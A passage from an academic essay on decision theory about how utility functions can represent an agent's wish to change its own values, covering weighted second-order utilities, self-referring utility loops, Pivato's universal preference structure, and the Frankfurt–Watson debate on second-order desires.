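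No choice of bonus will fix this, because the additive form always ranks the lives in the same order, whatever tastes the listener has. In the earlier table, the listener ranked simple music first if they kept the tastes of s and complex music first if they acquired the tastes of c, and a sum of two terms can't reproduce that. So the additive form is suitable if the agent wants certain values however its life goes, or if the awkward combinations are never available, but otherwise one has to rank pairs.

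### Weighting the utilities the agent could have

Pettigrew discusses an approach in which how good each life is also depends on the agent's possible future values. His example is his own struggle over whether to adopt a child. Suppose he currently values adopting less than remaining child-free, but would prefer to be someone who values adopting more. If he adopts, he will come to prefer being a parent, and if he doesn't, he will go on preferring to be child-free.

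Pettigrew calls the approach the Utility of Utility Solution, and says that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to it. The agent has first-order utilities for ways the world might be, leaving aside which values it has, and second-order utilities for having various first-order utilities. The agent could choose whatever maximises its second-order utility. Or, "perhaps better", it could maximise a weighted sum of the first-order utilities it could have, each weighted by its second-order utility for having it. Under either rule, the agent should adopt.

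Pettigrew puts the weighted sum in words. In symbols it is

W(x) = the sum, over all value states t the agent could have, of w(t) × u_t(x)

where w(t) is how much the agent wants to have the values of t. If the listener's weights are 0.3 for s and 0.7 for c, the two lives score

simple-music life: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5

complex-music life: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9

so the listener should choose the complex-music life.

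The two versions of the rule agree here, but they don't always. Suppose the listener would rather keep their present tastes, with weights of 0.6 for s and 0.4 for c. A listener who maximises second-order utility will stay in s. But the weighted sum is 4 for the simple-music life and 4.8 for the complex-music life, so it favours the change even though the listener prefers their present values. The weighted sum favours complex music whenever c has more than a third of the weight, because the gap between the two lives is 8 under c and only 4 under s.

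This threshold depends on the two value states sharing a scale. If we halve the numbers for c, which still represent the same preferences, the gap shrinks to 4 and c needs more than half of the weight. (Finding a common scale, and finding the weights, are separate problems of measurement.)

Using second-order utilities as weights also requires them to have a meaningful zero, which ordinary utilities don't have. Adding 1 to every value of a utility function normally makes no difference, but here it can change the recommendation. Suppose the listener's second-order utilities are 0.9 for s and 0.1 for c. The simple-music life then scores 5.5 and the complex-music life 2.7. Adding 1 to each second-order utility makes them 1.9 and 1.1, and the scores become 12.5 and 13.7. The recommendation switches to the complex-music life, although the listener's second-order preferences haven't changed.

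Probabilities do have one, and the same formula makes sense if the weights are probabilities. Some philosophers believe there is a single correct utility function and people's own utilities are their best estimates of it. Pettigrew calls this the One True Utility Solution and thinks it relies on an implausibly strong view of value. Under this solution, a listener who is 70% confident that c is right about music and 30% confident that s is right would also give the two lives 6.9 and 2.5. But being fairly sure that quartets are better differs from wanting to love them, so it matters which one the weights measure.

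The weighted sum also differs in that it scores a life alone, rather than a life together with a set of tastes. The complex-music life would still score 6.9 if the listener kept the tastes of s and went to quartets every night anyway. This does no harm in the adoption example, because Pettigrew expects the new values to come with the child. But if the agent might take up a life without acquiring the values that go with it, the weighted sum can recommend a life that the agent will only endure.

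Pettigrew objects that second-order utilities can change along with first-order ones. Someone who is child-free might be glad to have the values that go with it, yet expect to become a parent who is equally glad to have a parent's values. In the music example, the listener might have weights of 0.9 for s and 0.1 for c now, and the reverse after moving. The present weights favour simple music by 5.5 to 2.7, and the later ones favour complex music by 8.3 to 1.5. The agent could use third-order utilities to choose between the two sets of weights, but those might change too, and so might fourth-order ones. Pettigrew concludes that the approach is incomplete at best, though he thinks it deals with Giang's case. He also doubts that second-order utilities should have authority over the agent's choices, but that is a separate question from how to write the function.

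The weighted sum is most useful for an agent that is torn between several sets of values and wants to give each some weight. It is less useful for a listener who has already decided to have the tastes of c, since the bonus represents the same preference with fewer assumptions.

### Preferences as things to rank

Jeffrey's approach needs no separate function for values, because it treats a preference as a proposition to rank like any other. The agent can rank "I prefer complex music to simple music" against "I prefer simple music to complex music" just as it can rank "it will rain" against "it will stay dry". Moutafakis notes that Jeffrey's connective "pref" belongs to the same grammatical category as C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication, which means that one thing necessarily follows from another.

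To put numbers on this, we can use Jeffrey's general theory of decision, in which utilities belong to propositions. The utility of a proposition is the average of the utilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. Take the listener's ranking of the four pairs from the first table, and suppose that people have a 90% chance of living the life their tastes favour. Then

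"I prefer complex music": 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4

"I prefer simple music": 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6

so the listener would prefer to prefer complex music. If the chance falls to 50%, both propositions are worth 4 and the listener no longer minds which preference they have. This is reasonable, because there is less point in loving quartets if you may not get to hear them.

This approach lets the agent have a view about one preference without specifying a whole set of values. People often wish they liked exercise more than television, for example, without having any idea what their other preferences would be. But the propositions can be vague. "I prefer complex music" is true of the listener in c, who assigns 9 and 1, and also of someone who assigns 5.1 and 5 and so barely prefers it.

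We also can't tell from the numbers whether the listener wants the preference for its own sake or for the company it would probably bring. To find out, we have to compare propositions in which the company is the same.

### Goals that take functions as inputs

So far, s and c have been labels for sets of values, but the formula can also include the utility functions themselves. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes goals as higher-order functions, which take other functions as inputs. Economists already use some of these. "Max" takes the function that assigns 6 to staying and 2 to moving, and returns 6, the highest value. "Arg max" takes the same function and returns staying, the choice with that value.

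Hedges and colleagues define a context as a function from the agent's choices to their outcomes. A goal, which they call a quantifier, takes a context and returns the set of outcomes the agent considers good. Maximising is one example, but a goal can also depend on how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent might be able to earn a large sum of money in several ways, some of them illicit. An agent that cares only about the amount will take the largest sum. The usual way to model an agent with scruples is to add "earned illicitly" to the description of the outcome. Hedges and colleagues instead leave the outcome as a sum of money and let the goal depend on the whole context. Ranking pairs of value state and outcome applies the usual method to tastes, since it adds the listener's tastes to the description of the outcome.

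The functions that Hedges and colleagues use as inputs lead from choices to outcomes, and are not the agent's own utility functions. But the same way of writing goals works for utility functions too. Let u be the first-order utility function that the listener will have. Their goal could be

G(u, x) = u_s(x) + 5 if u(complex) > u(simple), and u_s(x) otherwise

The listener gets the bonus in c because 9 is more than 1, and would also get it with any other utility function that ranks complex music higher, so one line covers infinitely many value states.

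The rule should depend only on features of u that stay the same when u is rescaled, such as which life ranks higher. Suppose the bonus were instead 0.6 times the difference between u(complex) and u(simple). For c, that is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which is enough to make the change worthwhile. If we halve the numbers for c, the bonus falls to 2.4 and the change is no longer worthwhile, even though the listener would end up with exactly the same tastes.

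Hedges and colleagues also discuss agents whose goal is to find a fixpoint rather than to maximise. A fixpoint of a function p is an input x that p leaves unchanged, so that p(x) = x. A voter who wants to back the winner has this kind of goal, because they want their vote to match the result. Two elections might have the same possible winners but differ in which votes would match the result, so it isn't enough for the voter to rank the winners.

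Applied to values, p could take each value state the listener might adopt and return the one they would then want to have. If the listener would want c from either starting point, c is the only fixpoint. Pettigrew mentions the possibility of a person who would want a parent's values while child-free and a child-free person's values while a parent, in which case there is no fixpoint. Hedges and colleagues assume that an agent in such cases is equally satisfied with any outcome, but it would be at least as natural to say that this person is satisfied with none.

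### Whether the agent ever had the function it wants to change

An agent's utility function is supposed to describe what the agent wants. One objection to all of these forms is that if the agent wants to change the function, then the function doesn't describe what the agent wants, so it was never the agent's utility function.

This argument proves too much. The machine that made itself averse to breaking promises so that Alice would trust it got 7 instead of 0 by its old utility function. That function described everything the machine wanted at the time, so what it wanted gave it good reason to replace the function. Wanting something therefore doesn't generally include wanting to go on wanting it.

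The argument is partly right about the listener, though. Someone who knew only that the listener assigns 6 to simple music and 2 to complex music would wrongly predict that they'd turn down the lessons. The complete ranking of pairs gives the right prediction. It also avoids the objection, because it can put (c, complex) on top even though the listener would have a different ranking after moving there. But if the complete ranking is enough to predict the listener's choices, perhaps it is the only utility function they have, and the first-order one comes from describing them incompletely.

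Pettigrew considers a similar challenge, which he credits to the philosopher Sarah Moss. Someone might say that their present utilities encode everything they value now, including how much consideration they want to give to the values they have at other times. If so, an ordinary utility function already takes those values into account, and there is no further question about how to combine them with present ones.

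Pettigrew's reply depends on what utilities are. According to constructivists, an agent's preferences come first. If the preferences are orderly enough, a mathematical theorem guarantees that some combination of probabilities and utilities will reproduce them, and having those utilities just means having preferences that can be reproduced this way. Realists think utilities are real states of mind on which people base their preferences. Pettigrew concedes that the challenge would succeed if constructivism were true. But he is a realist, partly because realism fits how people deliberate. They think about what the world is like and what they value, and then work out what to prefer.

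A realist can distinguish local utilities from global ones. Local utilities are the values that change over a person's life, such as how much Aneri values conformity now and how much she would value it as a police officer. Global utilities are the ones the person should use to make a decision. How the global utilities should depend on the local ones is then a real question, and pointing out that the global ones already include the answer doesn't settle it.

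Wedgwood, for one, doesn't use "utility" in the way this requires. He takes an agent's utility function to be just a measure of how strongly the agent prefers some prospects to others, and contrasts this with Lara Buchak's suggestion that it might correspond to a real mental state. On his usage, the listener's utilities are 7 for moving and 6 for staying.

Still, the distinction between first-order and complete utilities doesn't depend on realism. The listener will choose simple music if offered a ticket for one night that won't affect their tastes, but will also accept lessons that will change their tastes. A constructivist can accept both facts because they concern preferences. The first-order utility function describes choices in which the listener's values stay fixed, and the complete ranking also covers choices in which they change. This is enough for the ranking of pairs and for the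 bonus, because both use only the listener's current preferences.

The weighted sum also requires a way to compare the 9, which comes from a value state the listener has never been in, with the 6 they assign today. The listener's choices between tickets and lessons don't provide one. A constructivist could choose weights afterwards to match whatever the listener decides. But that doesn't help a listener who wants to know how much the 9 should count before deciding, because there is no choice yet from which to derive the weights.

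## When a utility function that refers to itself is well defined

The bonus and the ranking of pairs both take values as inputs, but neither needs its own total in order to work that total out. Some wishes seem to need it. Suppose the listener likes simple music and is also pleased, over and above the music, that their life is going well by their own lights. If u is the first-order utility of a life and k is the weight the listener puts on their own overall utility U, then

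U = u + kU

and U appears on both sides. This is the simplest self-referring utility function. It is well defined if it gives each life exactly one number, and we would also like that number to make sense. Both depend on k.

### The simplest loop

With u = 6 and k = 0.5, the only solution is U = 12, because 12 = 6 + 0.5 × 12. We can also approach 12 by repeatedly adding half of the latest value to u. Starting from 6, this gives 9, then 10.5, then 11.25, and the distance to 12 halves each time.

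With k = 1, the equation becomes U = 6 + U, which no number satisfies. With k = 2, it becomes U = 6 + 2U, and the solution is −6, which is negative even though the listener likes both the music and being well off. Starting from U = 6 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 18, then 42, then 90, moving further from −6 each time.

In general, U = u/(1 − k). Staying in s has a first-order utility of 6, and moving to c has 2. With k = 0.5, the totals are 12 and 4, so the listener stays, as they would without the loop. With k = 2, the totals are −6 and −2. The loop has reversed the listener's preferences, so they move.

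A negative k would suit someone who distrusts their own contentment. With k = −0.5 the total is 4, and repeated substitution converges to it. With k = −2 the equation still has a solution, 2, but repeated substitution gives 6, −6, 18, −30, with ever larger swings. The range in which substitution converges is therefore −1 < k < 1.

Inside that range, if k is the same in every value state, the loop only rescales u, so it can't affect the choice or represent a wish for new tastes. Suppose instead that k is 0 in s and 0.75 in c, because people who love quartets take more pleasure in their own happiness. Moving is then worth 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 and staying is worth 6, so moving is better. But if we subtract 1 from both first-order utilities, moving is worth 4 and staying is worth 5, so the choice reverses. A loop of this kind therefore needs a utility scale with a meaningful zero, just as the weights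 in the weighted sum did.

### Two components that care about each other

Loops are more useful in a modular utility function, where each component's value can depend partly on another's. Economists have studied the same equations for decades as a model of people who care about each other's happiness.

Suppose the listener has one component with the tastes of s and another with the tastes of c:

U1 = u1 + aU2

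U2 = u2 + bU1

Take a week with room for both kinds of music, so that the first component gets its 6 and the second its 9. If a and b are both 0.5, the solution is U1 = 14 and U2 = 16. This checks out, since 6 + 8 = 14 and 9 + 7 = 16. For any weights, the solution is

U1 = (u1 + a × u2)/(1 − ab)

U2 = (u2 + b × u1)/(1 − ab)

as long as ab isn't 1. If u1 goes up by 1, U1 goes up by 1 straight away. That raises U2 by b, which raises U1 by a further ab, and so on. The increases add up to 1 + ab + (ab)² + ..., which is 1/(1 − ab) if ab is less than 1. So when neither weight is negative, the condition for a sensible solution is ab < 1. (If one weight is negative, ab has to be above −1 as well for the rounds to settle down.)

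In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) collect examples of what happens when such conditions fail. In one, taken from the economist David Pearce, two people each have a utility of 1 plus the other's utility. Here ab = 1 and there is no solution. In another, each person puts a weight of 2 on the other's utility. For the listener's two components this would give U1 = −8 and U2 = −7, although both are getting the music they like and each wishes the other well. Pearce comments that no plausible process of adjustment leads to such a solution. If u1 falls by 1, then U2 falls by 2, which takes another 4 off U1, and both utilities keep falling.

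The condition applies to the product of the weights because the individual weights depend on units. If we double every number for the first component, a doubles and b halves, but ab stays the same. One weight can therefore be greater than 1, as long as the other is small enough. With a = 2 and b = 0.4, the product is 0.8 and the solution is 120 and 57. These totals are large because a product so close to 1 multiplies every effect by five.

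The listener's simple-music life gives u1 = 6 and u2 = 1, and the complex-music life gives u1 = 2 and u2 = 9. With both weights at 0.5, U1 is 6.5/0.75, or about 8.7, for either life, so the first component is indifferent. If a is any larger, U1 is higher for the complex-music life, even though the first component likes simple music, because U1 also gives weight to the second component's utility. The weighted sum of the two value states switched at the same point, where c had a third of the weight, because U1 ranks lives by u1 + a × u2, and a weight of 0.5 against 1 is a third of the total.

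With more components, we can write the weights as a table of numbers A, in which each row holds the weights that one component puts on the others. The system is then U = u + AU, and its solution is

U = (I − A)⁻¹u

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, showed that the theory of "dominant-diagonal" matrices covers the well-behaved cases. For weights that aren't negative, the requirement is that we can choose units for the components so that each one's weights on the others add up to less than 1. In the example with weights of 2 and 0.4, measuring U1 in units 2.2 times as large turns the weights into about 0.91 and 0.88, so it passes. Bergstrom extended the theory to infinitely many people, which he needed for families in which every generation cares about others.

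Checking the components two at a time isn't enough. If there are three components and each puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the other two, the two weights within any pair multiply to 0.25, well below 1. But if all three have the same first-order utility u, each total has to equal u plus itself, which is impossible unless u is 0. Each total would be 5u if the weights were 0.4, and −5u if they were 0.6.

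None of this requires the equations to be linear, but nonlinear ones can also fail by having more than one solution. Ray and Vohra describe two people who love each other, each with a utility equal to the square root of the other's. The equations hold if both utilities are 0 and also if both are 1, which Ray and Vohra read as a couple who could both be unhappy or both be happy. That seems true of some couples, so having two solutions might be accurate rather than a mistake in the model. But the function then doesn't determine what the situation is worth to the agent.

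### Taking the loop apart

There is a way to avoid all these conditions, which is to split each utility into a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is what the component gets from the music. The indirect part is a weighted sum of the *direct* parts of the others, so nothing depends on itself:

U1 = u1 + a × u2

U2 = u2 + b × u1

For the week with both kinds of music and weights of 0.5, this gives 10.5 and 12. Weights of 2 are no trouble either, and give 24 and 21. (One can also avoid loops by putting an agent's selves in order of time, as Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, do by letting each period's utility depend only on present consumption and later utility.)

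Each component now cares about how much the other enjoys the music but not about how well the other is doing overall. With two components and ab < 1, this doesn't change how lives are ranked. The new totals of 10.5 and 12 are the old totals of 14 and 16 multiplied by 0.75, and the same factor applies to every life.

Suppose there are three components, where the first cares about the second, and the second cares about a third that wants early nights. With weights of 0.5, the full system gives U1 = u1 + 0.5 × u2 + 0.25 × u3. A split that copies only the original weights leaves out the early nights term, u3, so we would have to add it with its weight of 0.25. We can always do this when the system converges. Ray and Vohra report that Paul Samuelson considered building up utilities level by level in this way, but didn't pursue it because, if the process converges, each person's utility is a function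 of everyone's direct utilities anyway.

So when a linear loop has a sensible solution, we can write the same preferences without the loop. When it doesn't, the split still gives an answer, but we have to choose the weights ourselves because there is no sensible solution to match.

Suppose one component of the listener decides what to play at home and the other decides which concerts to go to. Each cares about its own choice and the other's utility, but not directly about the other's choice. Ray and Vohra prove that, under certain conditions, if neither component can do better by changing only its own choice, then no other combination of choices would make one better off without making the other worse off. The conditions are that the system has exactly one solution for every combination of choices, that it doesn't explode, that both remain true when we hold some of the utilities fixed, and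 that each utility responds to the others without sudden jumps. The theorem applies to components that are hostile to each other as well as to friendly ones.

An example that Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom shows what can go wrong otherwise. Hatfield and McCoy each enjoy up to one unit of whiskey and hate each other, so each has a utility equal to his own whiskey minus twice the other's utility, which makes ab equal to 4. The only solution gives each man a utility of two thirds of the other's whiskey minus a third of his own. Neither will drink, because drinking makes the other happier and lowers his own utility. Both end up with a utility of 0, although each would have 1/3 if both drank a full unit.

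In the prisoner's dilemma, too, both players do badly when each does what is best for themselves. Ray and Vohra show that the game can be written as a system of people who care only about each other's utilities, but only if the system breaks one of the conditions. They take this as a reason not to demand well-behaved systems everywhere. If people care about what others do, as well as how happy it makes them, forcing their preferences into this form will produce a badly behaved loop because the form doesn't fit those preferences.

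### Why there are never enough value states

The ranking of pairs has no numerical loop, because v(s; c, complex) is a number that the listener in s assigns. But it is circular in another way, because a value state includes a ranking of value states. We seem to need the complete list of value states before we can say what any of them is.

In a 2024 talk, Pivato presents this as a problem about freedom. He suggests that someone isn't fully autonomous if they can't choose their preferences, including the second-order preferences they would use to make that choice.

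Ideally, every possible ranking of value states and outcomes together would be the ranking of some value state in a single collection, so that an agent could in principle adopt it. Pivato calls such a collection fully autonomous.

A simple count suggests that a utility function that refers to itself cannot be well defined, because there are too few value states to cover every possible order of the pairs they form with lives. Two value states and two lives make four pairs, which can be ordered in 24 ways without ties, but two value states can have only two of those orders. Increasing the number of value states to 24 makes 48 pairs, which have about 10^61 possible orders. Adding value states always widens the gap.

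Having infinitely many value states doesn't help. In any collection of value states, however large, the listener in each state prefers either simple or complex music for someone with exactly those values. The listener in s ranks (s, simple) above (s, complex), and the listener in c ranks (c, complex) above (c, simple). We can then construct a contrary ranking that puts simple music first for someone in a given value state exactly when the listener in that state does not. It puts (s, complex) above (s, simple) and (c, simple) above (c, complex), and reverses the preference for every other value state.

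No value state in the collection can have the contrary ranking. If one did, its ranking would place simple music higher for someone with that value state exactly when it didn't. The collection therefore leaves out at least one ranking. We could add a value state with that ranking, but then we could construct another contrary ranking for the larger collection. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which mathematicians use to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

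### How continuity helps

Pivato avoids the obstacle by excluding discontinuous rankings. He assumes that some value states are closer together than others, and likewise for outcomes. He then requires that a listener who ranks one pair strictly above another also rank any pair close enough to the first above any pair close enough to the second.

The contrary ranking breaks this rule. A series of value states can have ever weaker preferences for simple music in their own case, approaching a state with no preference. The contrary ranking prefers simple music for the state with no preference, because that state doesn't prefer it for itself. But it doesn't prefer simple music for any state in the series, however close that state is to having no preference, so a tiny change in the value state can remove the ranking's preference.

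Requiring rankings to be continuous also solves the counting problem, because it leaves few enough rankings for a collection of value states to include them all. Something similar happens with ordinary functions. There are more functions from numbers to numbers than there are numbers, but only as many continuous functions as numbers, because a continuous function's values at the fractions determine all the rest. Pivato shows that one value state for each infinite sequence of zeros and ones is enough, provided that the outcomes form a suitably compact space on which we can measure distances, as any finite list of lives does.

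Some reasonable-looking rankings break the rule. If tastes are again measured from 0 to 10, a listener might always want the more refined taste and use the music only to break ties. They would rank taste 5 with a quartet above taste 5 with a folk song, but taste 4.999 with a quartet below taste 5 with a folk song, so a small change in taste reverses the preference. The theorem doesn't cover anyone who puts one value strictly before another in this way.

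### The universal structure

Pivato's main theorem goes further than full autonomy. He calls a set of value states, together with each state's ranking, a recursive preference structure, and proves that there is a *universal* one. This means we can map any other structure over the same outcomes into it in exactly one way that respects the rankings.

He builds it in levels. A first-level value state is a ranking of outcomes. If we ignore rankings that cover only some of the options, there are three such states for two lives: simple music first, complex music first, or neither. A second-level value state ranks pairs made up of a first-level value state and a life. There are six such pairs, and 130,023 ways to rank them, counting rankings that leave some pairs uncompared. Third-level value states rank pairs made up of one of those 130,023 rankings and a life, and the levels continue without end.

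The levels fit together because each ranking has a summary at the level below. The summary of a second-level ranking puts simple music first only if that ranking places every pair with simple music above every pair with complex music. A value state in the universal structure is an infinite sequence of rankings, one from each level, where each is the summary of the next.

The universal structure already includes all the levels, so adding another produces no new value states. If we pair its value states with outcomes and list every continuous ranking of those pairs, each ranking already belongs to exactly one of those value states. The space of value states is therefore a fixed point of this construction, much as the number 12 is a fixed point of 6 + 0.5U.

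Game theorists had used the same method for beliefs about beliefs, such as one player's belief about what another thinks the first one thinks. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) describes how they build universal models of these beliefs through a sequence of levels. However, *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) notes that structures describing what players *know*, as opposed to how likely they think things are, have no universal version. So the existence of one for preferences needed a proof.

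The theorem concerns the options available to an ideally rational agent. Pivato says he isn't describing how people form their preferences. The agent has full information, so the model doesn't cover choices with uncertain results, such as taking lessons that might not work. The rankings also don't measure how strong a preference is.

Despite the name "universal", the map into the universal structure can also merge different value states, as it does in the music example. In the ranking of pairs that made the listener want to move, s and c both use the same order, from best to worst: (c, complex), (s, simple), (s, complex), (c, simple). This order doesn't put both pairs with one kind of music above both pairs with the other, so s and c have the same first-level summary, which ranks neither kind of music first. The second level describes value states only by their first-level summaries, so it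 can't separate s from c, and neither can any later level. The map therefore sends both to a single value state that has no preference between the two kinds of music.

This happens because a value state in the universal structure consists only of its ranking. "A taste for simple music" and "a taste for complex music" are labels we attached to s and c from outside the structure. Pivato proves that two value states stay separate if they differ in some preference about outcomes that is strong enough to hold whichever values the agent has. If the listener in s wanted simple music even with the tastes of c, and the listener in c didn't, the map would keep s and c separate. For a listener whose musical preferences depend on their tastes, the small table of eight numbers is more informative than its image in the universal structure.

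### Pairs an agent would keep

Even with a well-defined ranking for every value state, an agent may have nowhere to settle. Recall that a pair is recursively optimal if no other pair beats it by the ranking of its own value state. In symbols, (t, x) is recursively optimal if there is no pair (t′, x′) for which

v(t; t′, x′) > v(t; t, x)

The same t comes first on both sides, so the value state inside the pair is also the one used to evaluate the pair. Two small changes to the listener's numbers produce very different results.

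| Pair | Restless s | Restless c | Contented s | Contented c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, simple) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| (s, complex) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (c, simple) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c, complex) | 7 | 9 | 2 | 9 |

The restless listener in s would most like to love quartets and have a life full of them. Once there, they would most like to go back to their folk songs, an outcome to which c now assigns 10. Neither (s, simple) nor (c, complex) is recursively optimal, and the two pairs in which the music doesn't match the listener's taste are worse still. If changing were free and instant, this listener could switch back and forth forever, approving of each change when they made it.

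Each move gains the listener 1 unit of utility by the values they have at the time. If changing also took away 1.5 units, they would stay wherever they happened to be. Both positions would then be stable in practice, though the listener would still prefer to be in the other one.

Having more value states can help too. Suppose tastes run continuously from 0 to 10, and a listener with taste t would ideally have taste 10 − t. Listeners at the two ends want to swap, like the restless listener, but someone at 5 wants to stay at 5. Such a point exists whenever the ideal taste varies continuously with the present taste along a scale like this. The ideal at 0 can't be below 0 and the ideal at 10 can't be above 10, so the ideal and the present taste must be equal somewhere on the scale. If the listener ranks pairs of taste and music by how close they are to the ideal, this taste together with its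 ideal music is recursively optimal.

If the ideal jumps, there may be no fixed point. For example, a listener might want 10 whenever their taste is below 5 and want 0 otherwise. The shape of the space can also rule out a fixed point. If tastes formed a circle, like the months of the year, a listener could always want the taste slightly further round. Pivato therefore assumes a fixed point in his own version of this example.

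The listener may never reach such a point, even if it exists. When the ideal is 10 − t, someone who starts at 2 moves to 8 and then back to 2. When the ideal was 4 + t/2, each move halved the distance to 8. As in the simplest loop, each round brings the listener closer only if k is between −1 and 1. Here k is how much the ideal taste shifts when the present taste shifts by 1, which is −1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

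A recursively optimal pair always exists in the universal structure, but for a trivial reason. The structure includes every continuous ranking, even the one that ranks nothing above anything else. An agent with that ranking prefers no other life to its own, so all its pairs are recursively optimal. Similarly, an agent in the single value state formed by merging s and c can be content with either kind of music. Pivato proves that the map into the universal structure preserves recursive optimality. The music example shows that the converse fails, because (s, simple) becomes recursively optimal there even though the listener in s wanted to leave that state.

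The contented listener, who has lost interest in the new taste, has the opposite difficulty, because (s, simple) and (c, complex) are both recursively optimal, since each ranks first in its own column. Pivato gives an even starker example, in which two value states agree about which outcome is better and differ only in that each ranks itself above the other. Only comparisons within a column count, so the fact that 9 is more than 6 is no reason to choose (c, complex). Unless there is a reason to trust one column over the other, where the listener starts will decide where they end up.

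## Whether second-order values should overrule first-order values

The listener in s prefers simple music but wishes they preferred complex music. So far we have treated this wish as a bonus added to the score for the music, so the listener should move to c only if the bonus is greater than 4. Some philosophers think that a wish about one's own desires deserves more authority. If the second-order preference overrules the first-order one, the listener should move even if the bonus is only 1, although moving then scores 3 and staying scores 6.

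### The case for letting the second order decide

Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain from the drug to win out over his craving. By forming this second-order volition, he *identifies* with the desire to refrain. He makes that desire more truly his own and distances himself from the craving, so he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. A wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one wins, so neither outcome is a defeat for him.

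The strength of the craving seems irrelevant here. Few people would advise the unwilling addict to take the drug on the grounds that it would satisfy his strongest desire. If the listener has withdrawn from their taste for simple music in the same way, the strength of that taste may be little reason to stay in s.

But the listener differs from the addict in two ways. First, Frankfurt's volitions concern which of a person's existing desires will move him to act. A man who wants to be moved by a desire to concentrate on his work must already have that desire. So the theory fits a listener who already has some liking for quartets, and wants to act on it, better than one who has none. Second, the unwilling addict hates his addiction, whereas the listener enjoys simple music and is only a bit embarrassed about it.

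In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and valuing something as desiring to desire it. On this account, complex music but not simple music could be a value for the listener, even though they would rather hear simple music tonight.

The definition alone doesn't give the listener a reason to change, since they could agree that they "value" quartets in this sense and still ask why that should outweigh all their enjoyment of songs. The mention of ideal conditions provides a better answer, because it tests whether a wish would survive better information. Perhaps the listener wants to love quartets only because they imagine that people who do have richer inner lives, and would lose interest after getting to know a few such people.

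However, the liking for simple music might pass the same test. If it does, the test gives the listener no reason to rank the wish above it. If it doesn't, the listener has a reason to rank it lower, but the reason is that it failed the test, not that it is first-order. A lot also depends on which conditions are ideal and who "we" are, and Lewis lists both among the questions his definition raises.

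### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) replies to Frankfurt that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires, none of which has a special position. A person could also be a wanton about their second-order desires. For example, the listener might want to love quartets because their friends do, and want to love folk songs because their grandparents did, without caring which of these wishes wins. The added desires would bring them no closer to a decision.

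Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. This helps the objection, because it is hard to see why a capricious wish about one's tastes should overrule a taste one has enjoyed for years.

Watson explains the addict's trouble by distinguishing valuing something from desiring it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value in doing so. Roughly, a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good life. The addict is unfree because his craving moves him independently of these values, and we can explain this without second-order desires.

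Watson also thinks Frankfurt gets the order of explanation wrong. People usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing. Once they have decided, the same reasons lead them to want their desire for that action to be the one that moves them to act. The second-order volition therefore results from the judgement about what to do, and gets whatever authority it has from that judgement.

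It therefore matters what the listener's 6 for simple music measures. Watson contrasts two men who give up sex. One thinks celibacy will make his life most fulfilling, but that he loses something good by giving up sex. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees nothing good in acting on them. If the listener is like the first man, giving up simple music means a loss of 4, and the new taste has to be worth more than that. If the listener is like the second man, the 6 and the 2 only measure how strongly each kind of music attracts them, so giving up simple music is no loss and any bonus is enough.

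The listener in the music example is meant to see something good in simple music, like the man who sees something good in what he gives up. Overruling the listener's liking for it is therefore more serious than overruling a craving, and the case of the addict doesn't show that the listener should do so.

Watson's distinction can also count against the second-order wish. He notes that someone whose upbringing made them averse to divorce may remain averse to it even though they see no justification for staying married. Similarly, if the listener's parents taught them to look down on pop songs, their embarrassment about their tastes might not express anything they now judge to be good.

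A defender of Frankfurt could reply that values can conflict too. The listener might believe that a good life includes both the songs they grew up with and learning to love difficult things. Watson accepts that a person may be unable to resolve some of these conflicts. By separating their values from mere desires, the listener can learn which considerations count, but not always what to do.

### What a second-order preference can recommend

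Suppose that second-order preferences overruled first-order ones in every choice. If the listener were offered a ticket for one night, which wouldn't affect their tastes, they should then choose the quartet, even though that evening is worth 2 to them and the alternative is worth 6. This wouldn't give them anything they wanted, because they wished to love quartets and the evening would bring them no closer to that.

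A weaker proposal is that the wish should add weight to the preference the listener would like to have. If we add 5 to the quartet's score tonight, it beats simple music by 7 to 6. But in the formula, the 5 is a bonus for having the tastes of c, and one evening won't give the listener those tastes, so the quartet should still score 2.

A second-order preference therefore bears on an action to the extent that the action changes or preserves the agent's first-order preferences. It gives the listener a reason to take lessons, and it could give someone who already loves quartets a reason to keep attending them through a busy winter to keep the taste. Suppose one evening is a hundredth of the listener's musical life, so that choosing the quartet lowers that life's value by 0.04 on the scale we use for whole lives. With a bonus of 5, acquiring the taste is worth 1 more than not acquiring it. The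 evening is then worthwhile if it raises the listener's chance of acquiring the taste by more than 4 percentage points.

On this view, the wish and the listener's other preferences belong in the same ranking, and neither overrules the other. The wish counts for as much as the listener cares about it.

Frankfurt's defenders could object that a volition can concern the present. The addict who locks the drug away may want his desire to refrain to move him now, and may not be trying to change his future cravings. We can include this volition in the ranking by treating "refraining, moved by the desire to refrain" as an outcome with its own value. The addict might protest that no amount of craving should outweigh that outcome. Watson explains this without giving the volition a special rank. An unsatisfied desire can cause suffering, but that is a reason to get rid of the desire, and a cold shower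 or a tranquilizer may do this as well as giving in. The craving itself then adds nothing to the value of the drug.

### The regress

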